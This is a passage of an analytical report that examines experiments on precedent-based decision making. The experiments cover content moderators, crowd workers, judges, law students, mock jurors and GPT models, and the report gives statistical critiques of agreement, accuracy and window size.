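Agreement needs separate treatment because annotators can agree even when they mark cases carelessly. With the fifteen retrieved cases of 2025, careless marking could produce a high kappa. Suppose 11 of the 15 cases point towards "remove" and an annotator marks five at random. At least three of the five will point towards "remove" in 2,772 of the 3,003 possible selections, so her bound decision will be "remove" 92% of the time. Two such annotators will agree with probability 0.923² + 0.077², or about 86%.

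To convert this agreement rate to kappa, suppose half of the new cases lean 11–4 towards "remove" and half lean 11–4 towards "keep". Both decisions are then equally common overall, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.858 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.72. The result depends heavily on how unevenly the retrieved cases split.

| Split among the 15 retrieved cases | Random marker follows the majority | Two random markers agree | Kappa |
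|---|---|---|---|
| 8–7 | 57% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 9–6 | 71% | 59% | 0.18 |
| 10–5 | 83% | 72% | 0.44 |
| 11–4 | 92% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 12–3 | 98% | 96% | 0.91 |
| 13–2 or more | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The highest kappa in either of Chen and Zhang's experiments was 0.737, for bound decisions on r/Games. The other two forums reached 0.605 and 0.489. People who marked at random would reach values like these if the retrieved cases typically split between 10–5 and 11–4, so the kappas don't show whether the forum members marked at random.

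Other lazy strategies produce even more agreement, since annotators who all mark every case, or all mark none, always agree. A high kappa is therefore no reason to prefer case law grounding to plain copying, which gives perfect agreement and needs no annotators. Using annotators is justified only if they make the decisions more accurate.

Accuracy is harder to get by accident. With 11–4 splits, random markers would match the r/Games score of 89.3% only if the majority of the retrieved cases were right about 96% of the time, and then nobody would need to select precedents. The crowd workers' accuracy of about 60% in 2023 is weaker evidence of judgment than it looks. Copying scored at most 50% on those cases, but Chen and Zhang had counted a tie among the ten nearest as an error when they selected them. Suppose ten of the 48 cases were ties and copying got 24 of the others right. Guessing on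 the ties would raise the score to about 29 of 48, or 60%, and random marking would do only slightly worse. With enough ties, careless workers could have produced the whole pattern of 2023, including free answers no better than chance.

### A control that needs no new participants

Choosing precedents at random would show whether participants' judgment adds anything to the effect of the majority rule. For each participant and each new case, a computer would count how many precedents the participant marked, draw the same number at random from the same retrieved cases, and apply the same majority rule. Repeating this a few thousand times would give the range of accuracies and kappas that binding produces by itself. If the real kappa falls inside that range, binding alone is enough to explain the agreement. If it is clearly above the range, the participants' choices contributed something.

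A stricter version would account for people who mark whichever cases are at the top of the screen. If a participant marked the first, second and sixth cases for one comment, the computer could mark the same positions for a different comment. This would preserve her tendency to mark certain positions but break the link between her markings and the content of the cases.

The rules arm could also have a bound version. Its participants ticked the guidelines they had used, and most forum rules are prohibitions, so a computer could derive "remove" whenever someone ticked at least one. Comparing these derived decisions with decisions bound by precedent would be fairer than comparing free decisions with computed ones, though still imperfect, because some people may tick a rule that they considered but found unbroken. Chen and Zhang similarly used the free decisions in this arm because a tick doesn't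 show how the person applied the rule.

### What the copying and oracle lines show

In 2025 Chen and Zhang plotted their participants' accuracy beside two reference lines. One is the nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the decision from the most similar case. The other, the *oracle*, shows the accuracy of a perfect selector. It counts as correct whenever at least one retrieved case has the same decision as the reference, because someone who marked only that case would get the right answer.

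The distance between participants and the copying line measures how much their selection raised or lowered accuracy. This is the most useful comparison in the figures, but Chen and Zhang's significance tests compare case law grounding with rules, not with copying. Copying also scores differently from marking cases at random. Where 11 of 15 cases point the right way, copying is always correct, while random marking is correct 92% of the time. A group that scores a little below the copying line may therefore still be reading the cases, though copying would be more accurate for the forum.

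The oracle line is much less informative, because in a large window it is nearly perfect whatever the program retrieves. If the retrieved cases were unrelated to the new one, and every possible decision were equally common among them, the oracle would still score as follows.

| Retrieval window (k) | Two possible decisions | Five possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 49% |
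| 5 | 97% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 96% |

The oracle scores nearly 100% at fifteen cases because at least one of the cases shown almost always had the right answer. This doesn't show that a sensible person could have told which cases to mark, or that the retrieval was any good. When only a few cases are shown, the oracle's score is a real limit, because a decision bound by those cases can't be correct if they all went the other way.

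### How many past cases people need

Each extra case adds work and more unpleasant material to read, which Chen and Zhang count as an emotional burden on moderators. Some of their participants also worried about the privacy of the people whose old comments they saw in full. A window of five cases instead of fifteen would cut the reading by two thirds.

Chen and Zhang therefore estimated accuracy for windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases. Every participant marked 15 cases, and the researchers simulated the smaller windows from those marks instead of running separate experiments. For a window of five, they dropped any marked case that was not among the five closest.

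Accuracy had no consistent relation to window size, and the differences between one size and the next were not significant. In most groups accuracy levelled off, at about three cases for the toxicity raters who had not been targets and about five for r/Coronavirus, but r/Games was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with very small windows, and in two groups accuracy fell at first as the window grew. In r/AmItheAsshole it rose with a few cases and then declined. Even with the best window, accuracy in that forum was not significantly higher than with rules (p = 0.079), and this p-value overstates the evidence because that window was chosen as the best of five.

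At k = 1 the simulation doesn't measure human judgment, because the computer adopts the closest case's decision whether or not the participant marked that case. Participants, copying and the oracle must therefore all have the same accuracy there. The computer also uses a fallback at k = 3 whenever dropping the more distant cases leaves a participant with no marked precedent. The left end of each curve therefore depends more on the retrieval program than on people's judgment.

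The simulation also assumes that people would mark the three closest cases the same way if they saw only those three. They might not, because a past comment that looks like a poor match beside fourteen others may seem acceptable beside two, and someone with fewer cases to read may read them more carefully. Participants gave their free answers after seeing all fifteen cases, so those answers can't be used to simulate seeing only three. As a result, nobody can tell from these data whether three well-chosen cases would help an unbound moderator more than fifteen do.

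The levelling-off points probably won't carry over to a working forum either. Each group had only about 100 past cases, so a window of fifteen covered roughly a seventh of the archive, and the last few cases in it may have had little in common with the new one. Chen and Zhang suspect that the density of past cases around each new one explains the differences between groups. A forum with many thousands of past decisions could fill the same window with much closer matches. It could choose its own window by testing different sizes on decided comments it had held back, though people would have to mark precedents for each of those comments.

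### Fixed examples in written instructions

Crowd work has long used examples, but they are usually part of the instructions and the same for every item. Chen and Zhang noticed that some Reddit communities also put examples in their guidelines, so the rules arm of such an experiment may already contain a few cases. Their free answers test whether retrieving cases separately for each decision helps.

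They cite *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) for the claim that examples improve annotation. The paper tested seven common pieces of advice about writing Mechanical Turk tasks, each on the same small job. Workers extracted information from a picture and entered it in a required form, which included shortening a web address. One version of the instructions broke all seven pieces of advice. Seven others each followed one, such as using bullet points, naming the tools to use or giving examples. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 in all.

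Accuracy with examples differed by 20 percentage points from accuracy with the version that followed no advice. With so few workers, a difference had to reach 32 points to be significant, and none of the seven versions that followed advice differed by that much. Naming the tools came closest, at 30 points. Wu and Quinn still recommend concrete examples, because the version with examples did 40 points better than the version that let workers answer each question independently of the others. This compares two kinds of advice, so it is weak evidence that adding examples helps. Better evidence comes from the later image-labelling experiment by Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, in which workers with examples were nearly always more accurate.

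The task was also different. Many of Wu and Quinn's workers failed to shorten the web address, and an example can quickly correct that mistake because it shows the right form to copy. An example of a removed comment doesn't settle whether the next one is bad enough to remove. On a subjective scale, past items can instead serve as anchors for the levels, as Chen and Zhang mention. They connect this idea with Goldilocks, a 2021 annotation method they developed with Daniel Weld. A toxicity rater would have a sample post for "2" and another for "3" to compare against, which might address the disagreement between neighbouring ratings that remained after binding.

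Wu and Quinn found one significant difference from their plainest version, and it concerned length. When the instructions explained in detail when the requester would accept or reject the work, they ran to 199 words, compared with about 90 for the other versions, and the share of workers who took the job after looking at it was 45 percentage points lower. Fifteen retrieved comments for every decision can easily exceed 199 words, and the extra reading may also put off volunteer moderators, who are as free to leave as crowd workers.

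## Experiments with judges, law students and jurors

Merely seeing past decisions had no clear effect on most of Chen and Zhang's participants. Past decisions might influence professional judges more, because judges are trained to work from them and do so in their jobs. Researchers have tested this by giving many judges the same case with different precedents.

### One war-crimes appeal and 32 federal judges

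Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The tribunal had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of aiding war crimes by supporting the Serb forces that committed them in Bosnia. The main question on appeal was whether knowingly helping those forces was enough for a conviction, or whether he must have directed his help specifically at the crimes. Posner and Saran (2026) describe the materials in detail in *Judge AI*, where they repeated the experiment with language models.

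Each judge received one earlier decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber. Half got a decision holding that specific direction was not required, which supported affirming the conviction, and half got one holding that it was required, which supported reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The trial judgment was nearly identical for both men.

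The precedent had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points (p < 0.01). Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character.

The rates in each condition can be calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report for 31 of the judges and for 91 law students who later decided the same appeal.

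| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges who affirmed | Students who affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 91% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 7 of 7 (100%) | about 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 5 of 6 (83%) | about 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 7 of 8 (88%) | about 61% |

By these counts, the judges affirmed 14 of 15 convictions of the unsympathetic defendant and 9 of 16 of the sympathetic one, a gap of 37 percentage points instead of 45. One missing judge can't account for the whole discrepancy, so the two publications probably counted some decisions differently. Three judges reversed the conviction but wrote reasons suggesting that they meant to affirm it, so their decisions could have been counted either way.

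The judges affirmed 65% of convictions when the precedent supported affirming and 86% when it supported reversing, the opposite of the expected pattern. Posner and Saran attribute this to the small sample. Their regression estimates a difference of 15 points in the unexpected direction, with a margin of error from 11 points in the expected direction to 42 points in the unexpected one. A modest effect of precedent is therefore still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the data.

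No judge could have read all the material in 55 minutes, and this may matter. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words and the precedents about 37,000, but a judge reading 250 words a minute gets through only about 14,000 words in that time. Most judges must have learned what the precedent held from the lawyers' briefs and a few passages, whereas a moderator can read the whole of an old comment in a few seconds.

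The effect of sympathy also has more than one possible explanation. Posner and Saran note that a judge might treat remorse as evidence that the defendant never had the guilty state of mind the crime requires, which would make it legally relevant. The defendants also differed in nationality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nationality on the judges from that of remorse.

No judge mentioned the defendant's character in the written reasons. Spamann and Klöhn found that the reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations. By Posner and Saran's count, 61% of the judges cited precedent. A citation is therefore poor evidence that the cited case influenced the decision. The same applies when moderators cite a past case to justify removing a comment.

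### More judges, and students who followed the precedent

Thirty-two judges is a small sample, and American federal judges might be unusual. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States an international criminal appeal to decide, again with up to 55 minutes. The precedent came in three versions, which disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. It was a horizontal precedent, from a court of the same rank, and so generally had less authority than a ruling from a higher court. The judges also chose a prison sentence after seeing a short, medium or long one that might anchor their choice.

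The precedent had a barely detectable effect. Spamann and colleagues estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the anchor and the defendant's legally irrelevant traits, and their margin of error rules out an effect much larger than those. If the three versions were evenly distributed, about 100 judges saw each, so the margin of error on a difference in affirmance rates was at most about 14 percentage points. The result is therefore much firmer than the one from 2016.

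Judges from common-law countries did not differ from judges in civil-law countries, where codes are the main source of law, in how they used the documents or in their written reasons. Individual countries did differ, but the differences did not correspond to the two legal traditions.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools on the original war-crimes appeal and found that the students behaved differently. About 92% of the students affirmed when the precedent supported affirming, compared with about 60% when it supported reversing. The defendant's character made almost no difference to their decisions. The students also looked through the documents in a different pattern from the judges and gave different reasons.

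So a single persuasive precedent can move people by about 32 points. It is less clear why the students followed it. They may have treated the task as an exam with a right answer, or the judges may have learned from experience to look past a weak precedent when they think the result is wrong. Either explanation would fit the data. Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed such experiments in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and concluded that lay people usually behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks, and that only studies with real judges plausibly show what judges do.

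Written law doesn't seem to affect judges' decisions much either. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. They varied which law applied, whether it was a rule or a standard, and which side was more sympathetic. A rule fixes the answer in advance ("no driving above 55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves more to the judge ("drive with reasonable care"). Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, so the large effect found in 2016 doesn't appear in every kind of case.

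An experiment that compares two halves of a group of 61 judges has a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points, so it could miss a useful effect. But Holste and Spamann describe the effect of law in the few direct experiments as "puzzlingly weak", so the failure of precedents to influence judges is no reason to think that rules would do better.

There is evidence from real courts that judges respond to past cases when these are easy to find. For *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases, and the articles influenced how judges reasoned. This finding is about which precedents judges use, and it doesn't show whether judges with the articles agreed more with one another.

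### Following a precedent and agreeing with colleagues

The laboratory experiments have the same limit. Every judge in the war-crimes study received a precedent, and only its direction varied, so the study can show whether precedent affects decisions but not whether judges with a precedent agree more than judges without one.

Precedent can influence decisions without making them much more consistent. When everyone decides the same yes-or-no case, agreement depends only on how lopsided the vote is. Of the students whose precedent supported affirming, 92% affirmed, so two of them picked at random would agree about 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Of those whose precedent supported reversing, 60% affirmed, so two of them would agree only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

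If 85% of students would have affirmed without any precedent, their agreement would have been 75%. The precedent for reversal would then have made the group less consistent, because it changed many students' minds but not all of them. If students would have split evenly without a precedent, either precedent would have raised agreement. No one tested students without a precedent, so we can't tell which happened.

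### Jurors who saw earlier awards

Experiments on damages do include a group without past cases. American juries often have to set a sum for pain and suffering, or for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for outrageous conduct. Judges give them little help in their instructions and may tell them there is "no exact standard". In 2001 a US appeals court recommended telling whoever sets the award the amounts awarded in similar cases. English courts routinely do this, but most American courts have not adopted the practice.

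*The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering* (Bavli and Mozer, 2019) tested two objections to using past awards as a guide, first on 5,458 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and then on another 2,521. The first objection is that past awards are themselves erratic, so using them could preserve their errors. The second is that no two cases are the same, and a badly chosen set could pull the new award up or down.

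Bavli and Mozer compared a vague written rule with the same rule plus non-binding past outcomes. Each participant read a paragraph about one of two cases. In one, a carmaker had concealed a defect in its airbags, and a driver suffered brain damage in a crash. In the other, a company had dumped waste in a river, and a young mother was dying of cancer. Participants then read a realistic jury instruction, which served as the vague rule, and named a sum to award. Most were also told what juries had awarded in "previous similar cases", as a list of five awards, a range or an average, and that they could use or ignore this information.

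Bavli and Mozer derived the fictional past awards from a pilot study in which 400 people set awards without guidance. Some sets of past awards were centred on the pilot's median award, and others were deliberately far too low. Each kind included sets with a narrow range and sets with a wide one. The sets for the airbag case were as follows.

| Past awards shown | The five sums | Spread of new awards, compared with no past awards |
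|---|---|---|
| Centred, narrow | $500,000 twice, $1m three times | smaller |
| Centred, wide | $10,000, $52,500, $1m, $5m, $10m | larger |
| Too low, narrow | $50,000 twice, $100,000 three times | smaller |
| Too low, wide | $1,000, $5,250, $100,000, $500,000, $1m | smaller |

Bavli and Mozer measured spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the award a quarter of the way up the ranking and the one three quarters of the way up. In the airbag case, those two awards were $100,000 and $3 million without past awards, a spread of $2.9 million. Past awards reduced the spread overall, but sets that ranged widely around the right centre increased it. Spread also rose in several comparisons in the cancer case, where the wide set ran from $200,000 to $15 million. In the second experiment, Bavli and Mozer used past awards that varied less, and spread fell in every condition.

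So the first objection is partly right. When past cases disagree with each other, the people who read them pick up some of that disagreement. Past cases reduce disagreement only if they vary less than the answers people would have given without them. If a forum's moderators have decided similar comments in contradictory ways, showing those decisions to newer moderators might make them less consistent.

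Even so, extreme awards were rarer with guidance. In the airbag case, 13 of 249 people without guidance (5.2%) awarded more than $50 million, compared with 23 of 2,502 people with it (0.9%). In the cancer case, the share awarding more than $100 million was 4.1% without guidance and 1.3% with it.

Michael Saks and colleagues found something similar in 1997 with pain and suffering awards in personal injury cases. According to Bavli and Mozer, a range of past awards, a range with an average, and a set of examples all reduced the variability of awards, with little or no effect on their size. A legal maximum worked badly and sometimes made awards both larger and more variable. But Saks and colleagues used pilot studies to match the past awards to the new cases, so they did not test what happens when the match is poor.

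### Badly chosen cases and the average award

Participants gave lower awards when Bavli and Mozer showed them past awards that were too low than when the past awards were well centred. In the second experiment, the past awards were about three times too high, and participants gave higher awards. Participants followed five similar sums more closely than five widely spread ones, even when all five similar sums were wrong.

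Well-centred sets did not change the median award, but they changed other averages. The ordinary mean often fell because fewer people named enormous sums. In the first experiment, the mean of the logarithms, which gives more weight to differences among small awards, generally rose. Bavli and Mozer think the highest figure in a set may raise some awards.

They conclude that past awards improve accuracy even when badly chosen, because the reduction in spread far outweighs the shift. But they define the correct award as the median of what people award without guidance, and no outside authority has said that $1 million is right for the airbag case. Most of what they call accuracy is therefore what this report calls agreement.

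Bavli and Mozer's main measure also makes a downward shift in awards look almost harmless. It is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the correct award, which equals the variance plus the square of the average shift. Squaring gives huge weight to the few people who award tens of millions of dollars. Without guidance, the error in the airbag case was 146 trillion (in squared dollars), even after they capped awards at $50 million. If every participant had awarded no punitive damages, each would have been $1 million off and the error would have been 1 trillion, over 99% lower.

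Bavli and Mozer also capped awards much lower, at $5 million and $10 million in the two cases, and measured error as the distance from the correct award instead of the squared distance. Past awards still improved accuracy. The sets of past awards that were three times too high are a harder test because awards have no upper limit. Error fell in every condition with those sets too, though not always significantly. The conclusion therefore holds for the sets they tried, but the size of the improvement in the main analysis is a poor guide to how much harm a bad set can do.

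The participants were individuals who earned 20 to 30 cents each. Real juries deliberate, which may narrow the spread of awards a little. In a study that Bavli and Mozer cite, the variability of pain and suffering awards, as a percentage of the average award, was 179% for individual jurors and 146% for juries.

### From courtrooms to comment sections

Jurors became more consistent when they saw past awards, even though they were free to ignore them, while Chen and Zhang's crowd workers agreed much less when they were free to ignore precedents than when they had to follow them. The kind of answer required probably explains much of this difference. Someone deciding how much money to award for a stranger's suffering may not know whether thousands or millions are expected, so any earlier award gives them a sense of scale. A moderator choosing between "keep" and "remove" already knows the options.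 Toxicity ratings fall between these cases because the five levels are already labelled, but people can still disagree about what deserves a 3.

The jurors also saw only the amounts awarded in earlier cases, not the facts, so they couldn't judge which cases resembled the new one. An average alone worked about as well as a list. The experiment therefore supports showing people past outcomes, but it can't support the step of case law grounding that selects cases.

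A shift in the average is also more dangerous for yes-or-no decisions, because they can't be approximately right. If past awards move everyone from scattered guesses around $1 million to $900,000, nobody is far off. But if past cases persuade a moderator to remove a comment that should have stayed, she has made the wrong decision.

A more basic difference between the war-crimes precedent and a retrieved comment is that the precedent answered a question of law, whether a crime has a certain element. A judge could apply that answer like a written rule, without comparing the facts of the two cases. A removed comment usually comes with no such legal answer, so the moderator has to judge how closely the new comment resembles it.

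The judges also had only one precedent, which was weak, while Chen and Zhang's participants had fifteen. Fifteen decisions that mostly agree are harder to dismiss than one, and narrow sets of awards had more influence, which suggests that people respond to such agreement. Nobody has tested whether judges would follow fifteen consistent precedents on a single point.

The tribunal's decision was also only persuasive, so the judges could depart from it, as Chen and Zhang's participants could in their free answers. The court experiments are therefore evidence about the effect of showing people precedents, but not about whether requiring people to follow them improves accuracy.

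It is unclear whether moderators are more like the judges or the students. A new moderator who wants to learn what a forum expects may follow its past decisions, as the students followed precedent. A moderator with ten years' experience may have firm views about which comments are harmful and, like the judges, act on those views while citing past decisions. Chen and Zhang tested crowd workers and ordinary forum members, so their results may not hold for the people who run a forum.

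A person's character may be relevant to moral judgment. A court that convicts a man for lacking remorse has made a legal mistake, but readers deciding who was at fault in a family quarrel can reasonably care whether the writer is sorry. If two quarrels are otherwise the same but only one writer apologised, the earlier verdict may not apply to the later case. A reader who departs from it could be using the precedent properly, but a study that scored only whether people followed precedents would count this as a failure.

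## The same tests given to language models

Chen and Zhang gave the tasks from both of their papers to people and to a language model. Posner and Saran gave a language model the war-crimes appeal that judges and law students had decided. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether gains found in people also appear in models, because the people and the models worked on the same tasks from nearly the same materials.

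### GPT-3.5 on the hard cases of 2023

In 2023, Chen and Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the 48 personal conflicts and 48 Reddit comments that their crowd workers had judged. In the precedent test, a single prompt gave the model the new case and the retrieved past cases with their outcomes. The model went through the past cases one by one, noted whether each was a precedent, counted the outcomes among the precedents and stated a decision. In the rules test, it went through the community's guidelines in the same way. Both prompts began with two worked examples from the workers' tutorial.

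GPT-3.5 got 42 of the 48 moral verdicts right with precedents (87.5%) and 30 with rules (62.5%). On comment removal, it got 45 right with precedents (93.8%) and 34 with rules (70.8%). Chen and Zhang ran each condition once and report no significance test. But an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of at most 0.023 for moral verdicts and 0.013 for comment removal, however the errors in the two conditions overlapped. The evidence that precedents improve moral verdicts is therefore stronger for this model than for the crowd workers.

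Copying the retrieved decisions can't explain these scores. Chen and Zhang chose cases on which copying scored at most 50%, with ties counted as errors. Even if every error was a tie and the model guessed half of the ties correctly, copying would have scored about 75%. GPT-3.5 scored well above that on both tasks.

So the model had some other way of telling which past cases to follow. It may have recognised which similarities mattered, as it was meant to, or it may have remembered the answers. Chen and Zhang note that the posts and comments were public before the model's training ended, so the model may have learned from these communities, though they don't expect it to have seen the decisions on these particular cases. That assumption is less safe for the moral verdicts, because members of r/AmItheAsshole write their verdicts in replies to the post, so a program collecting training text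 could pick up both.

Memory could explain why GPT-3.5 did better than the workers in both conditions. It explains the gain from precedents less well, because the model judged the same cases with rules and could have remembered the same answers. Memory would explain that gain only if similar cases helped the model recall a verdict and guidelines did not.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the five groups of 2025

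For the 2025 paper, Chen and Zhang used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and changed the procedure. The model received one past case and its outcome per prompt, and answered only whether that case was relevant to the new one. After fifteen prompts, a computer derived the decision from the cases marked relevant, as it did for people. When the model was given rules instead of cases, it received the whole list of guidelines in one prompt and made the decision itself.

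The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people and models gained when they used precedents instead of rules.

| Task or group | People's gain | Model's gain | p-value for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, moral verdicts | 9.6 | 25.0 | not reported |
| 2023, comment removal | 10.9 | 23.0 | not reported |
| 2025, r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 | 0.006 |
| 2025, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 | 0.011 |
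| 2025, r/AmItheAsshole (comment removal) | 3.3 | 10.6 | 0.229 |
| 2025, toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| 2025, toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 | 0.006 |

(These are the gains stated in Chen and Zhang's text. The accuracies in their charts imply slightly different ones, by 0.6 points for people in the toxicity groups and by 2 or 3 points for the model on r/AmItheAsshole.)

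The model gained more than people in every row, but the sizes of the gains are only roughly comparable. On r/Coronavirus, for example, people judged ten comments, so each decision was worth ten points. The model's gain of 23.9 points isn't a multiple of ten, so it must have judged more comments than the people did.

People and the model gained most in different groups. Among the four groups with significant results, r/Games shows the smallest gain for people and the largest for the model. Both gained least on r/AmItheAsshole, perhaps because its past decisions are a poorer guide. But the model's p-value there, 0.229, implies a margin of error from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 28, so its true gain could be as large as on r/Coronavirus.

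The statistical evidence is stronger for the model than for people. Four of the model's five comparisons stayed below p = 0.05 after Holm's correction, while none of the five human comparisons did.

| Group | p-value | Multiplied by | Product | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 0.006 | 4 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
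| r/Games | 0.006 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| r/Coronavirus | 0.011 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 0.229 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

The products for r/Games and r/Coronavirus are smaller than the one above them, so Holm's method raises them to match it. A stricter correction would cover all ten tests at once, five on people and five on the model. Only the smallest p-value would then remain significant, at an adjusted 0.040. Correcting the two sets separately is defensible, though, because whether precedents help people and whether they help GPT-4 Turbo are different questions.

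### Other explanations for the model's gain

In both years the model could see how each past case had been decided. It could have judged the new comment first and then marked whichever past cases agreed with that judgment. If so, its accuracy with precedents would be the accuracy of that judgment, and the gain over rules would mean that the model judged better without the rules than with them. This is possible, since a list of prohibitions might make a model remove too much. Chen and Zhang could have checked by having the model decide some cases with neither rules nor precedents. They could also have hidden the old decisions, which in 2025 would have required deleting only one line of the prompt, because the computer that derives the final decision already has the outcomes.

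The 2025 prompt also defined relevance loosely. Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a case similar enough to support the same decision, but they told the model that a past decision is relevant if the new comment shows "some similarities" to the old one. Nearly every retrieved comment meets that test, since the computer retrieved it for being similar. If GPT-4 Turbo marked almost every retrieved comment as relevant, it was merely copying the nearest cases. Chen and Zhang did not test whether the model did significantly better than copying, just as they did not test this for people.

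On the toxicity task, the precedents also gave the model information that the rules lacked, as they had for people. Chen and Zhang used the same guidelines for both groups of raters, so in the rules condition GPT-4 Turbo had no information about which group's judgments to match.

Decisions from precedents also used more computation, each combining fifteen answers from the model, while decisions from rules used one. Combining answers cancels out some random errors, so a fairer comparison would run the rules prompt fifteen times and take the most common decision.

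Neither paper measured whether the model agreed with other models or with itself, so the accuracy gains don't show whether it became more consistent. A test of self-consistency would also need the random-marking control described earlier.

Chen and Zhang also didn't test free decisions on GPT-4 Turbo, though they had tested them on people. They say that a prompt containing all the precedents would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. In 2023, GPT-3.5 did state its own decision after reading the retrieved cases together, and it did very well. That suggests binding may matter less for a model than it did for the crowd workers, but the prompt came close to instructing GPT-3.5 to follow the majority of the precedents it had marked.

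The model's results are more informative than people's about how many cases to retrieve. GPT-4 Turbo judged each past case in a separate prompt with no memory of the others, so dropping the more distant cases afterward gives the same result as retrieving fewer cases in the first place, apart from random variation. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with the number of cases retrieved here either, and no step from one number to the next made a significant difference.

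### People's choices of precedent as examples for the model

In these tests the model chose its own precedents. If a model could instead learn from the precedents people choose, a forum could have a few members mark precedents for some comments and let the model imitate their choices on the rest.

In a 2023 test of GPT-3.5, Chen and Zhang replaced the two fixed worked examples in the prompt with one or two cases drawn at random from those the crowd workers had judged. For each example, they presented as correct the two precedents that the five workers had marked most often. They did the same with rules, using the two guidelines that workers had marked most often, and repeated the whole test five times with new random examples.

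With precedents, the model's accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. Chen and Zhang call the result inconclusive because the model was already so accurate. Without precedents, it made only three errors on comment removal and six on moral verdicts, so precedents could have raised accuracy by at most 6.2 and 12.5 points, respectively. The model may also have had little to learn from the workers' choices, since their agreement score on which precedents applied was below zero for both tasks.

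Accuracy fell with rules. Chen and Zhang suggest that people and models mean different things by a rule that "applies". In their view, a person may tick a rule she only considered, while the model may cite one to justify a decision it has already made. But the new prompts changed both the example cases and the choices attached to them. A test that isolates the effect of people's choices would keep the example cases the same and compare people's markings with random ones. It would also need harder cases, on which the model has more room to improve.

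### The war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran gave the appeal of the two invented defendants to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began the study. It received the full text of the facts, the lawyers' briefs and the statute. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long to fit in the prompt with everything else, so GPT-4o first summarised them, then decided the appeal using its summaries.

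Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times, using the same 25 seeds for every combination. A seed is a number that should fix the random choices a model makes as it writes, so the same seed and prompt should produce the same answer. Readers can calculate the results from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges who affirmed | Students who affirmed | GPT-4o runs that affirmed |
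|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | about 91% | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | about 92% | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | about 60% | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | about 61% | 18 of 25 (72%) |

GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs when the precedent supported affirming and in 76% when it supported reversing, a significant difference. It affirmed in 90% of runs with the sympathetic defendant and in 84% with the unsympathetic one. This is the opposite of what the judges did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o, like the students, is a formalist, meaning that it follows legal rules and ignores what the law treats as irrelevant.

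However, saying that GPT-4o "follows precedent" overstates the result. When the precedent supported reversing, the model still affirmed in 38 of 50 runs. It reversed in the other 24%, compared with about 40% of the students. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts affirm most decisions and the model's training text reflects this. If so, its decisions to affirm when the precedent supported affirming are weak evidence that it follows precedent, since it would probably have affirmed anyway. They did not measure the bias by running the appeal without a precedent.

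GPT-4o's written reasons suggest more respect for precedent than its decisions do. Its reasons mentioned precedent 99% of the time, compared with 61% for judges' reasons and 63% for students'.

### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to move GPT-4o towards the judges' pattern by changing the prompt. They measured the gap between GPT-4o and the judges as the average difference in affirmance rates across the four combinations, which started at 21 percentage points.

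Asking the model to predict how 25 judges would vote made the result slightly worse, at 23 points. Its predictions barely changed with the precedent or the defendant: it predicted 18 votes to affirm in three of the four combinations and 17 in the other.

Telling the model that real judges often consider sympathy, and that it should too, reduced the distance to 18 points, but sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions. The distance fell because the effect of precedent disappeared. Even so, 89% of the model's written reasons cited precedent, so its citations, like the judges', were not evidence that precedent had influenced the decision.

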